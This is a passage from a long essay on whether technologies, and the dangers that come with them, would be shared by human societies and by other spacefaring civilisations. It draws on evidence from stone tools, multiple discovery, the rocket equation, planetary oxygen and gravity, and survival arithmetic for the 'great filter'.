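Stone tools provide many more possible cases of repeated invention. In the Levallois technique, the toolmaker shapes a block of stone so that one final blow removes a flake of a planned shape. Daniel Adler and colleagues reported in 2014 that people at a site in Armenia were using it more than 325,000 years ago, alongside older methods. They argued that it had developed locally from the older hand-axe tradition, as it had elsewhere. Since toolmakers across much of the Old World had inherited that tradition, Powell would give this convergence less weight.

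Grooved spear points are a better example. About 13,000 years ago, the Clovis people of North America struck a long flake from the base of each point, leaving a groove that probably helped them attach it to a shaft. Between 8,000 and 7,000 years ago, people in southern Arabia also grooved their points. Rémy Crassard and colleagues, who described the Arabian points in 2020, noticed that many of the grooves began at the tip, where they would not have helped with attaching a shaft. They suggested that the makers were showing off their skill. If so, the two societies converged on the same technique for different purposes.

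Some of this convergence comes from the way stone breaks. Capuchin monkeys in Brazil bang rocks together and produce sharp flakes that look like early human tools, although nobody has seen them use the flakes to cut anything.

Other early inventions may have happened only once. *How a handful of prehistoric geniuses launched humanity's technological revolution* (Longrich, 2022, reprinted by Brewminate) describes technology speeding up about 500,000 years ago, after millions of years of slow change. Its main example is the bow. Longrich thinks that one hunter in southern Africa invented it and everyone else got it from there, although a weapon that useful seems obvious enough for separate peoples to have invented it many times. Wood and string rot, so other inventions of the bow could have left no trace, but Australia supports his view. People lived there for tens of thousands of years, hunted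 with spears and boomerangs, and never took up the bow.

People can also lose a technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago, and around 1800 the island had perhaps 4,000 people. The archaeologist Rhys Jones found that Tasmanians had made bone tools for thousands of years and then stopped about 3,500 years ago. They stopped eating scaled fish at about the same time. They had no spear-throwers, boomerangs or fishing nets, though mainlanders may have adopted some of these after the separation.

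The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. In his model, *N* learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person alive. The typical learner falls short by an amount *α*. Results vary by an amount *β*, so a few learners do unusually well, and the best of a large group will probably do better than the best of a small one. The average level of skill changes each generation by:

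−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577)

To keep a skill from declining, a population therefore needs at least *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners. If *α* is five times *β*, about 80 are enough. If it is nine times *β*, it takes about 4,500, more than the whole population of Tasmania. Difficult crafts therefore decline on a small island while simple ones survive, even though no one becomes less intelligent.

Dwight Read answered in 2006 that hunter-gatherers make elaborate tools when their food supply is risky, and that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. Giving up fish might have made sense if seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that learners don't usually copy the single best person, and that evidence from living hunter-gatherers doesn't show the expected link between population and tools. In support of that link, Michelle Kline and Robert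 Boyd had reported in 2010 that, among ten Pacific island societies, the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools.

The Polar Inuit of northwestern Greenland are a less disputed case. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. They probably hadn't given up the tools by choice, because they took them up again as soon as someone showed them how.

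### Many inventors with the same knowledge

Hundreds of discoveries and inventions in modern science and industry appear to have been made more than once. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

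The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that enough investigators must also be paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier he had gone further, hypothesizing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that the ones made only once need special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His reason was that researchers often drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it. But the hypothesis is hard to refute if every discovery with one discoverer counts as an interrupted multiple.

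The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,546 cases of multiple discovery. As Kelly recounts in *Convergence* (2010), the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this as support for inevitability, but it can also be evidence against it. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two or more men reach for the same apple in 264 cases, which looks like a lot of multiple discovery, but nobody reaches for another 368 of the apples.

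Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because they leave out the discoveries that had one discoverer. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looks for studies that include both. He reports a 1966 survey of scientists, which implies that someone else makes the discovery first on about 2.5% of projects. A near-complete record of work on protein structures gives 2.9%. Disputes at the US patent office suggest only about 0.02% for patents.

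Clancy used these figures to estimate what would happen if the first discoverer had never existed. If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance of making the discovery in any given year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is 54 to 67%. Important problems attract more people, which raises the yearly chance. If it is 10%, the chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy compares human knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere.

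In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) searched for other attempts at about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105, someone else had at least described a workable idea. For 72, two or more efforts succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, and some famous pairs did not qualify. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both vulcanised rubber, but Hancock seems to have started by taking apart a sample of Goodyear's.

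Potter also asked how long inventions had waited after they became possible. (Roughly) Daily reproduces his results, which use dates estimated by the AI model Claude. Of 166 inventions, 150 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, while eight could have appeared more than 1,000 years earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the aeroplane as a typical case, since a light enough engine existed by the late 1880s and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The list can't include useful inventions that nobody has thought of yet, so the true waits may be longer.

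These studies all take a particular body of knowledge as given. Edison and Swan could both make a light bulb because both knew about electricity, but their work is no evidence of how likely people were to discover electricity. This is Mokyr's main objection to Merton. He argues that individual inventors may be replaceable, but the knowledge they rely on may not be. Instead of asking whether we would have the light bulb if Edison had never lived, he asks whether anyone would have invented it if the Western world had never discovered electricity, and he thinks no one would have.

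Secrecy doesn't make inventors as independent as separated societies, because they may still have learned the same science. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries separately worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will keep going. Physicists had published the discovery of fission before the war, and all six teams had learned the same physics, so this is weaker evidence of inevitability than Kelly claims.

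People who share more information are more likely to invent similar things. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers from rival firms who developed mobile phone standards. Those who attended the same meetings were up to about five times as likely to come up with similar inventions.

When researchers share less, their work becomes less similar. Citations of enemy scientists fell by 85% after the First World War broke out, and Clancy reports that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year of the war. During the Cold War, an American mathematician was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied closely. These groups had started with the same textbooks and had been apart for only a few years or decades.

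### How much could have gone differently?

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy considers how different technology would be today if human history had taken another course soon after our species evolved. He first presents the case for strong path dependence.

New technologies are often combinations of older ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A society with 100 technologies can form 4,950 pairs, and one with 1,000 can form 499,500. If a combination can include any number of technologies, 100 technologies allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Inventors can try only a tiny sample of these, and they choose it rather haphazardly. A few of the technologies they find get an early lead, often by accident, and the lead grows because it attracts more users and research.

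Nuclear power shows how this can happen. The economist Robin Cowan traced the worldwide dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which chose them for its submarines in the 1950s. When electricity companies began to order reactors, that design already had years of development behind it, and it prevailed although other designs might have been as good. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) finds similar path dependence in how transmission networks developed in three countries.

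Clancy then argues that this has limits. The huge range of possible technologies matters less if only a small fraction of them are useful. People can also discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Mokyr compares this to the European discovery of America, arguing that if Columbus had stayed at home, someone else would have made the voyage and found the same continent.

Inventors also have an advantage over evolution because they can look ahead and skip combinations that obviously won't work. In the economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of innovation, researchers combine two existing ideas and, with enough effort and luck, get a third, which they can then combine with others. In such models, the number of possible combinations can grow so fast that progress continues even as the useful share shrinks. Clancy doubts that we can use these models to predict which technologies will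 appear, and writes in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that we can say very little about the exact form of future change.

He thinks policy and accident probably have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms would eventually appear in any rerun of history. The record of the Americas fits this fairly well, since cities, writing and metalworking all appeared there, though at different intervals and sometimes in a different order than elsewhere.

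The order in which a society develops technologies could matter a good deal for its survival. A society that learns to make vaccines before it learns to engineer viruses is safer than one that learns them in the reverse order, even if both end up with the same technologies.

### Was the industrial revolution likely?

Clancy's conclusion applies only to societies in which technology keeps improving, which he calls "hardly a given". Sustained improvement based on science began once, in northwestern Europe between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and other regions learned it from there. That it began only once proves little, because no other region had time to industrialise by itself. Japan, for example, was importing steam engines within about a century of James Watt's improvements. Biologists face the same problem when the first lineage to acquire an ability keeps others from evolving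 it.

Historians disagree about how much Europe's industrial revolution owed to luck. Mokyr thinks that if it hadn't happened in the West, it probably wouldn't have happened anywhere, at least in a similar form. He thinks Western knowledge of nature was different from that of the Chinese or the Aztecs, though not better or deeper, and that without it humanity would probably never have had computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. He is most struck that invention continued after about 1820, when the first burst of new machines was over. Earlier bursts had died out because people didn't understand why their techniques worked, and so had trouble improving them.

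Other historians give more weight to geography and prices. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. In his account, England then pulled ahead largely because it had conveniently located coal and could draw on land in the Americas. Robert Allen (2009) argued that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that would have lost money elsewhere. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), credited the fact that no empire reunited Europe after Rome fell, which left rival states to compete.

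Other scholars see industrialisation as the result of deep causes. Mokyr cites the economic historian David Landes for the view that major economic changes don't depend on accidents. Kremer's model leads to a similar conclusion, since more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. Roger Koppl and colleagues go further in *Explaining Technology* (2023), arguing that cars emerged without foresight or planning. The economist Arthur Diamond objects in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026) that the core of their model leaves no room for human agency.

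Much of this dispute is about why industry began in eighteenth-century Britain rather than in China or several hundred years later. But even a delay of 50,000 years hardly matters for the great filter. Suppose the right conditions have a 1% chance each century of coming together somewhere on Earth. An industrial revolution would then be unlikely in any given century, but the chance of at least one would be 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99.99% over 100,000.

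The calculation fails if the chance doesn't stay at 1%. Mokyr points out that a society may have more than one stable state, and one of them could be a world of farmers and empires in which growth starts now and then but always dies away. Humans spent most of their existence as hunter-gatherers, and could have continued that way for much longer. If most civilisations get stuck in such a state, the barrier would be an early filter, because it comes before they develop any technology that could destroy them.

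### From human societies to other species

Human societies have different histories, but their members have the same kind of body and brain and live on the same planet. Denning warns against treating the history of these societies as a general law. People have always used tools, she writes, but durable technology flourished only tens of thousands of years after our species appeared, probably because of a worsening climate and changing social patterns. Many groups with the same mental abilities never made that change, and she finds no uniform trend towards more complex technology. Some archaeological evidence suggests that people settled down to farm because a changing environment had ruined a way of life they preferred.

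She also shows how easily one assumption leads to the next. In *Cosmotheoros*, published in 1698, three years after his death, the astronomer Christiaan Huygens took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds of water. From water he inferred rain, then plants, then animals, and finally rational beings with houses, farms, wars and astronomical instruments.

A modern version of this question bears more directly on the great filter. The astronomer Guillermo Lemarchand described a "technological adolescence", in which a species can already destroy itself but has not yet learned to avoid doing so, and used human history to estimate how long it lasts. Two abilities define humanity's present stage, sending signals into space and destroying ourselves, and Denning asks whether they have to arrive together. Humans gained both at about the same time, but another species might gain one long before the other.

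Failures to converge are more informative about other species than successes are. If human societies with the same brains and hands don't all develop a technology, we have little reason to expect nearly every tool-making species to develop it. If they do all develop it, the cause may be something humans share that other species lack. Farming began separately in about ten places, but always among humans, who could live on seeds and roots and already lived in groups. A species of solitary hunters might never have a reason to farm.

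## Which technologies would other spacefaring civilisations share with us?

If technologies converge across species, something other than human nature must cause it. Four causes seem possible. The laws of physics are the same everywhere. Simple problems may have only a few simple solutions. Some abilities help with almost any goal. And where groups compete, whatever gives one group power tends to spread to the others.

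### One physics, few simple solutions

Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, suggests that only mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be universal. These limit what any technology can do (no signal can travel faster than light, for example), but they seldom guarantee that anyone will build it. Sheikh's *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) uses this distinction to rank technosignatures, the remotely detectable signs of technology. One criterion is inevitability, the share of technological species that would produce a given sign. Waste heat scores well because anything that uses energy gives off heat, while interstellar probes score badly because no physical law requires anyone to build them.

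Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that mathematics narrows the choice further. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) describes an experiment with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a short list of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the possible machines, starting with the simplest. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

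Minsky concluded that any mind that searches among simple processes will find arithmetic before it finds anything similar, because a different way of counting would take far more rules. He called this the sparseness principle. He also suggested trying to invent a number system that leaves out 4. If 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the system works again, the numbers have new names but the same properties as before.

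The principle is strongest for the simplest ideas. There are few short lists of rules and a huge number of long ones, so the number of possible designs grows quickly with complexity. Arithmetic is therefore a good candidate for convergence, and levers may be another, but the principle gives little reason to expect other civilisations to build any particular engine. Minsky called his arguments very weak and thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world.

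### Useful to all, or forced on all

Minsky's other argument was economic. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so some abilities are worth having whatever the problem is. More energy and stronger materials help whether someone is building a temple, a hospital or a warship. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

But a technology's usefulness depends on the alternatives. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla described how people across much of the Near East and North Africa gave up wheeled transport for camels between about the third and seventh centuries AD, because camels carried goods more cheaply and didn't need roads. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects similar cases from premodern societies, concludes that the technology tree has more viable branches than we would naively assume. It also considers the objection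 that such cases may be weak evidence about modern technology.

Competition can force societies to adopt a technology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained how in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He was discussing technological determinism, a family of views on which technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

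Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. In his account, they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Historians of the period would object that Japanese lords and villagers kept many guns throughout, although the designs barely improved. But his larger point still holds, because Japan could fall behind its rivals only while they left it alone.

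But Perry came from elsewhere on the same planet. If a single state like Tokugawa Japan had ruled the whole Earth, nobody could have arrived from outside to end its isolation. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect societies on one planet to grow alike. It would make two planets alike only if both had lasting rivalries and someone on each invented the technology.

### The completion conjecture

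Bostrom makes a much broader claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", a civilisation will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

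Bostrom argues that today's funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If a line of research is neglected, either people reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He allows that a rerun of history might have had no industrial revolution, and that technology might pass through bifurcation points, after which different histories have quite different machines. His conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't require other civilisations to share our implementations.

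He gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people might be able to develop another but never do so, even though research continues in other fields.

The condition excludes civilisations that stagnate permanently. The conjecture also has no deadline, which matters for the great filter because a civilisation might spread to other stars long before it obtained a particular deadly capability. As Bostrom notes, a civilisation may also obtain a capability without using it.

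### Chariots, jets and the charge of projection

Even if two civilisations eventually gain the same capabilities, they may never use the same machines. In *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, Ćirković (2022) criticises the hidden assumption that technological evolution is "ergodic", meaning that it gradually fills the space of possible designs. If it were, technologies would form a pyramid, with simple ones the most common and more advanced ones rarer.

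Ćirković imagines an alien who observes present-day Earth in great detail and notices two objects, perhaps a horse chariot like those of King Darius III in 331 BC and a jet aeroplane. Earth has a great many jets and hardly any chariots outside museums, even though a society that can build jets can also build chariots, but not the other way round. He argues that new technologies displace old ones in a discontinuous and contingent way that looks more like a bush than a pyramid.

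Ćirković argued against the idea that 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that passed through the solar system in 2017, might be an alien solar sail because sails are only slightly beyond our own abilities. Most Earth-like planets are much older than ours, with a median age of about 6.4 billion years by one estimate, so he expects their inhabitants to have given up solar sails, as we gave up chariots. He adds that "an alien artefact" is always at least as probable as "an alien artefact that is a solar sail", because the second description adds a condition. Similarly, a filter involving some kind of weapon is more probable than one involving nuclear weapons specifically.

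New technologies displace old ones less completely than the example of the chariot suggests. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with tanks, aircraft and more than 600,000 horses. A disused technology can also still be dangerous. People who no longer drive chariots still know how to build them, and a sufficiently deadly weapon needs to be used only once to destroy a civilisation. Ćirković's argument therefore casts more doubt on forecasts of what we would see through a telescope than on the idea that civilisations pass through similar dangers.

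Other critics doubt that intelligence normally leads to technological civilisation. In *Civilized Life in the Universe* (2006), Basalla traced scientists' ideas about extraterrestrials over several centuries and argued that scientists kept imagining them in humanity's image, with human science and machines. Djorgovski tells a story that fits this argument, from the early days of radio, when Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had detected signals from Mars. Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. But all three men were working at frequencies that can't get through the Earth's ionosphere.

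Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that a mind with perfect memory, unlimited senses and no fear of death would have no use for technology. Vinn presumes that successful technological civilisations eventually create something close to such a mind and then abandon their machines. Such minds might also arise without technology, by some unknown route.

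These objections weaken the great filter hypothesis less than they seem to. People expect alien engineers because they imagine aliens in their own image, but that doesn't show that there are none. Civilisations that eventually abandon technology, as Vinn imagines, have still lived through its dangers. Minds that bypass technology altogether are speculative, and unless they can cross space without machines, they wouldn't fill the galaxy with anything we could see. A technological filter only has to stop the species that would otherwise have spread, and those need spaceflight.

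### What it takes to leave a planet

Physics makes some demands on anyone who wants to travel in space, but it usually leaves several ways of meeting them.

| Requirement | Capability | Possible implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated energy | Release a lot of energy quickly and under control | Chemical fuel, nuclear reactions, powerful lasers |
| Propulsion | Reach orbital speed or more | Rockets, tethers, light sails |
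| Materials | Withstand heat, pressure and vacuum | Metals, ceramics, composites |
| Control | Navigate and correct errors in flight | Gyroscopes, analogue or digital computers |
| Survival | Keep travellers alive, or do without them | Closed life support, automation |

Of the needs that spacefaring civilisations would share, energy is the hardest to avoid. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, so each kilogram has about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, seven times what a kilogram of TNT releases. To reach the nearest star within a human lifetime of about 85 years, a probe must travel at at least a twentieth of the speed of light. A tenth of the speed of light would cut the trip to about 42 years, but each kilogram would then have as much kinetic energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT releases.

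For rockets, the mathematics is unforgiving. A rocket has to carry its own fuel, and it burns some of that fuel just to lift the rest. If *m*₀ is its mass at launch, *m*₁ its mass once the fuel is gone, *v* the speed it needs to gain and *u* the speed of its exhaust, then:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = *e*^(*v*/*u*)

A rocket must reach 11.2 kilometres per second to escape from Earth. With an exhaust speed of 3.4 kilometres per second, a simple rocket must weigh about 26 times as much at launch as it does when its fuel runs out. Chemical exhaust can't go much faster than 4.5 kilometres per second. Even at that speed, the weight ratio for reaching a tenth of the speed of light has nearly 2,900 digits, which means far more fuel than the observable universe could supply. Chemical rockets are therefore good enough for leaving a planet like ours, but fast travel between stars requires something else. *The Search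 for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews a range of proposals, from light sails to engines that would move whole stars. None of these is inevitable, but any civilisation that wants to travel that fast must handle the energy required.

Other spacefaring civilisations could differ from us more in their materials. Chinese engineers protected some of their early recoverable satellites with oak heat shields. But an engine has to hold burning gas at high pressure, and electronics need good conductors. Nobody has reached orbit without metal, and it is hard to see how anyone would.

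Spacecraft control has to be quick, but it doesn't require a powerful computer, or even a digital one. The German V-2 rocket of the 1940s steered with gyroscopes and a simple analogue computer, and the computer that guided Apollo astronauts to the Moon had about four kilobytes of working memory. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star, so every civilisation that sends an interstellar probe must have machines that can act without supervision. How intelligent those machines need to be is less certain.

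The need for closed life support is the easiest to avoid. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years, but the oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14% and their support team eventually had to pump more in. A civilisation could avoid this problem by sending only machines.

### Fire, water and weight

A species also needs a planet where it can start to develop technology. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, argue that advanced technology depends on fire, and figures from Mills and colleagues indicate that open fires need more oxygen than animals do. In experiments, paper did not burn in air with less than about 16% oxygen, while animals as large as the smallest mammals need perhaps 12%. A planet could therefore have clever animals that can breathe but can't light a fire. By some reconstructions,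 Earth had enough oxygen for such animals but too little for open fires for a few tens of millions of years, around 200 million years ago.

Without fire, nobody on that Earth could have smelted copper or fired bricks. But metalworking requires heat, and fire is one way of producing it. Balbi and Frank regard combustion as indispensable, though they mention focused starlight, geothermal energy and natural nuclear reactors as other sources of heat. Other chemicals can replace oxygen in combustion, although fluorine and chlorine are too reactive to build up in a planet's air.

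Each alternative to fire is hard to start with. Mirrors that focus enough sunlight to melt metal are difficult to make without metal or glass, and hot springs can't be moved, whereas anyone with wood can carry a fire to the ore. Some species might hammer natural lumps of gold or copper into mirrors and use those to melt metal. This would be much less likely to work than starting with fire, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

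Fossil fuels look easier to replace, though not in large quantities. Smiths worked iron with charcoal for thousands of years, and the V-2 burned alcohol made from potatoes. But the historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that by 1850, replacing the coal England burned would have taken a forest larger than the country. Without coal, industry might have grown slowly around rivers and plantations, or stayed small. Planets with enough oxygen for fire may often have some coal or oil, however. Oxygen builds up in the air when dead plants and algae get buried before they can rot, so an oxygen-rich atmosphere implies a lot of buried carbon, though not necessarily in seams that anyone can mine.

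Water is a greater obstacle. *Dependence of Biological Activity on the Surface Water Fraction of Planets* (2018) estimates that only about a tenth of worlds have both land and oceans, while half have no land. Fire is impossible under water, and Quiroga Rodríguez (2024), in *Introducing the Exoplanet Escape Factor and the Fishbowl Worlds*, points out that an underwater species would have to seal its electronics off from the sea. It might have little reason to try, since sound carries for hundreds of kilometres in water. Species in an ocean beneath an ice sheet would be even worse off. On moons such as Ganymede and Callisto the ice is probably over 100 kilometres thick, and *Life Before Fermi* (2018) suggests that intelligent beings below it might never learn that there is a universe outside.

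Ocean habitats seem to be far more common than land. Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) calculate in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* that if both were equally good at producing technological species, the odds of a species like ours arising on land would be only about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Either we are an exception or oceans are worse places for technology. Oceans might produce technological species less often, stay suitable for a shorter time, or have the right conditions on only a small share of worlds. Any of these three would mean that most technological species live on land, but the calculation can't show which explanation is right, and it rests on one example.

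Gravity also limits spaceflight. Hippke (2018), in *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult*, applied the rocket equation to a rocky planet with ten times Earth's mass and 1.7 times its radius. The escape speed there is 27.1 kilometres per second, which raises the ratio of a rocket's initial mass to its final mass from 26 on Earth to about 2,700. Real rockets need more fuel than the equation implies. Hippke estimates that sending one tonne away from such a planet would take about 9,000 tonnes of fuel, three times the launch weight of the Saturn V that sent 45 tonnes to the Moon, and that launching the James Webb Space Telescope would take 55,000 tonnes.

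Hippke considered chemical rockets plausible up to about ten Earth masses. Quiroga Rodríguez sets a slightly lower limit, at 2.2 times Earth's escape speed, and calls planets whose inhabitants can't leave "fishbowl worlds". Hippke's example, at 2.4 times Earth's escape speed, would count as one.

Neither limit is absolute. Reaching low orbit takes only about 71% of escape speed, which cuts the ratio on Hippke's planet from 2,700 to about 265, and a ship could then refuel in orbit. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (2018) proposes a momentum-exchange tether, which would give a spacecraft extra speed without extra fuel. On still heavier planets, Hippke thinks nuclear rockets may be the only option.

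### Why spacefarers would resemble one another

These obstacles make civilisations in general more varied and spacefaring ones more alike. Suppose a thousand species make tools, and a hundred of them live on land with enough oxygen for fire. If one in ten of the species with fire reaches space, and one in a thousand of the rest, there will be ten spacefaring species with fire and about one without. Fire users would then make up a tenth of toolmakers but more than nine-tenths of spacefarers.

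This selection effect helps the case for a technological filter. Bostrom's universality condition looks more reasonable if it covers only species that have already mastered heat, metal, electricity and automatic control, because those species share a good deal of physics and engineering. They would also have had to measure, record and calculate, as Minsky expected. The condition looks hopeless if it must also cover intelligent species without these technologies, such as octopus-like animals living under the ice of a distant moon.

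But each obstacle also means that fewer civilisations get far enough for a late filter to stop them. Balbi and Frank note that if oxygen-rich air turns out to be rare, that would partly explain the Great Silence. The conditions that make spacefarers alike are therefore part of an early filter, and the stricter they are, the less of the silence remains to be explained by a deadly technology.

The effect is also limited to what spaceflight requires. It gives us no reason to think that other spacefarers have nations, markets or wars. It makes a dangerous technology more common among them only if that technology, or the knowledge behind it, helps them get into space.

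### Which dangers come with spaceflight

High-energy weapons are the hardest shared technology to avoid. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a Soviet missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and any rocket that can put a tonne into orbit can also drop a tonne on a distant city. The danger grows as spaceflight improves. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that the ability to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also be used to direct them towards it. A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a planet with about twice the energy of the largest bomb ever tested, and a laser powerful enough to launch it would also be a weapon.

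These weapons may come too late to act as a filter, though. A civilisation that can send a probe to another star at that speed may be close to settling other worlds, after which an attack on one planet would not destroy it. The more dangerous period would be earlier, when a species has rockets but lives on only one planet.

Other spacefaring civilisations are less certain to have nuclear weapons. Humans had them 12 years before they had satellites, but reached orbit with chemical rockets, so a species could in principle begin spaceflight without nuclear physics. It would probably discover fission anyway, because anyone who studies matter closely will come across radioactivity. Whether it could then build a bomb would depend partly on its planet. On Earth, 0.72% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 decays faster than the rest,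 so on a planet that started with the same mixture but is two billion years older, the share would be about 0.14%. Engineers there could not run a reactor on natural uranium, as humans first did, and would find it harder to enrich. A species on a planet so heavy that it needed nuclear rockets to reach space would have to master fission first.

Any civilisation that seriously explores space would need autonomous machines, because signals take too long to arrive for remote control from home. A probe that can keep its antenna pointed at home is no threat, and is far from being a machine that could replace its makers. A self-replicating probe would be closer, since a machine that can mine, build and copy itself on an asteroid might do the same on its home planet.

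Engineered organisms have the weakest link to spaceflight. Any life that evolves must pass on information in some physical form, so a sufficiently skilled species could presumably learn to edit it. The completion conjecture implies that it eventually would, and medicine and farming would give it reasons to. But rockets don't require genetic engineering. Humans put a satellite into orbit 16 years before biologists first inserted recombinant DNA into a living cell, and a species that explored only by machine could reach other stars without ever learning to alter a virus.

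## How common and how lethal must a technology be to act as a great filter?

Even a deadly technology that nearly every spacefaring civilisation discovers could leave many survivors. Suppose that *N* civilisations reach our stage, that a share *a* of them finds the technology before spreading to other worlds, and that a share *d* of those then dies. The number of survivors is:

*N*(1 − *ad*)

If *N* is one million and *a* and *d* are both 0.999, about 2,000 civilisations survive. Half never found the technology in time, and the other half found it and survived. Any of them could fill the galaxy. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows *a* or *d* for any technology.

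Making the technology deadlier isn't enough, because the 1,000 civilisations that missed it would survive even if it killed all the others. To leave fewer than one survivor on average, *a* and *d* would both have to be about 0.9999995.

How common and how lethal the technology must be depends on how many civilisations have reached our stage. If 10¹⁶ had, as in Hanson's example, and 99.9% of them developed the technology and 99.9% of those were destroyed by it, about 20 trillion would survive. If only 100 had, the same percentages would probably leave none. So the more of the filter lies behind us, the less universal and less deadly a future technology has to be to explain the rest of it.

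### Full and partial filters

Hanson suggested one way the filter might be divided between our past and our future. To his nine or so hard steps in biology, he added one step for the right kind of planet and one for not destroying ourselves soon. If the chance of passing each of these eleven steps is one in a hundred, only one star in 10²² produces a visible civilisation.

In that sum, a technology that destroyed 99% of civilisations would account for the whole last step. This would be terrible news for us, but it would explain only two of the 22 powers of ten. If nuclear war destroyed all but one civilisation in a million, it would explain six and leave 16. If *a* and *d* were both 0.9, the technology would destroy 81% of civilisations, which would reduce their number only about fivefold.

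A partial filter is therefore enough to make our future bleak, and it needs much less convergence than a full one. Human history might support the claim that a share of 0.9 of civilisations develop a given technology, but not a share of 0.9999995. Even if all seven of the early civilisations that Trigger compared had developed it, the true share could easily be 0.9, since seven successes in a row would happen almost half the time at that share.

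Several dangers could also add up to a full filter. Three technologies that each destroy 99% of civilisations would together leave one in a million if the risks were independent, but surviving one probably makes it easier to survive the next. Oesterheld, in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, points out that each kind of filter favours particular survivors. Peaceful civilisations are more likely to survive war, for example, and well-coordinated ones are more likely to survive risks that require cooperation. A species careful enough to survive nuclear weapons may be careful with viruses too. If 1% of civilisations are unusually careful and have a 50% chance of surviving all the dangers they meet, 5,000 out of a million will survive even if all the others die.

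### The race to safety

A single share of deaths also hides the question of time. A civilisation might become safe by building self-sufficient settlements on several worlds, or by developing a reliable defence. Until then, suppose that it faces a constant yearly hazard *h*. If every civilisation needs exactly *T* years to become safe, the share that survives is:

*e*^(−*hT*)

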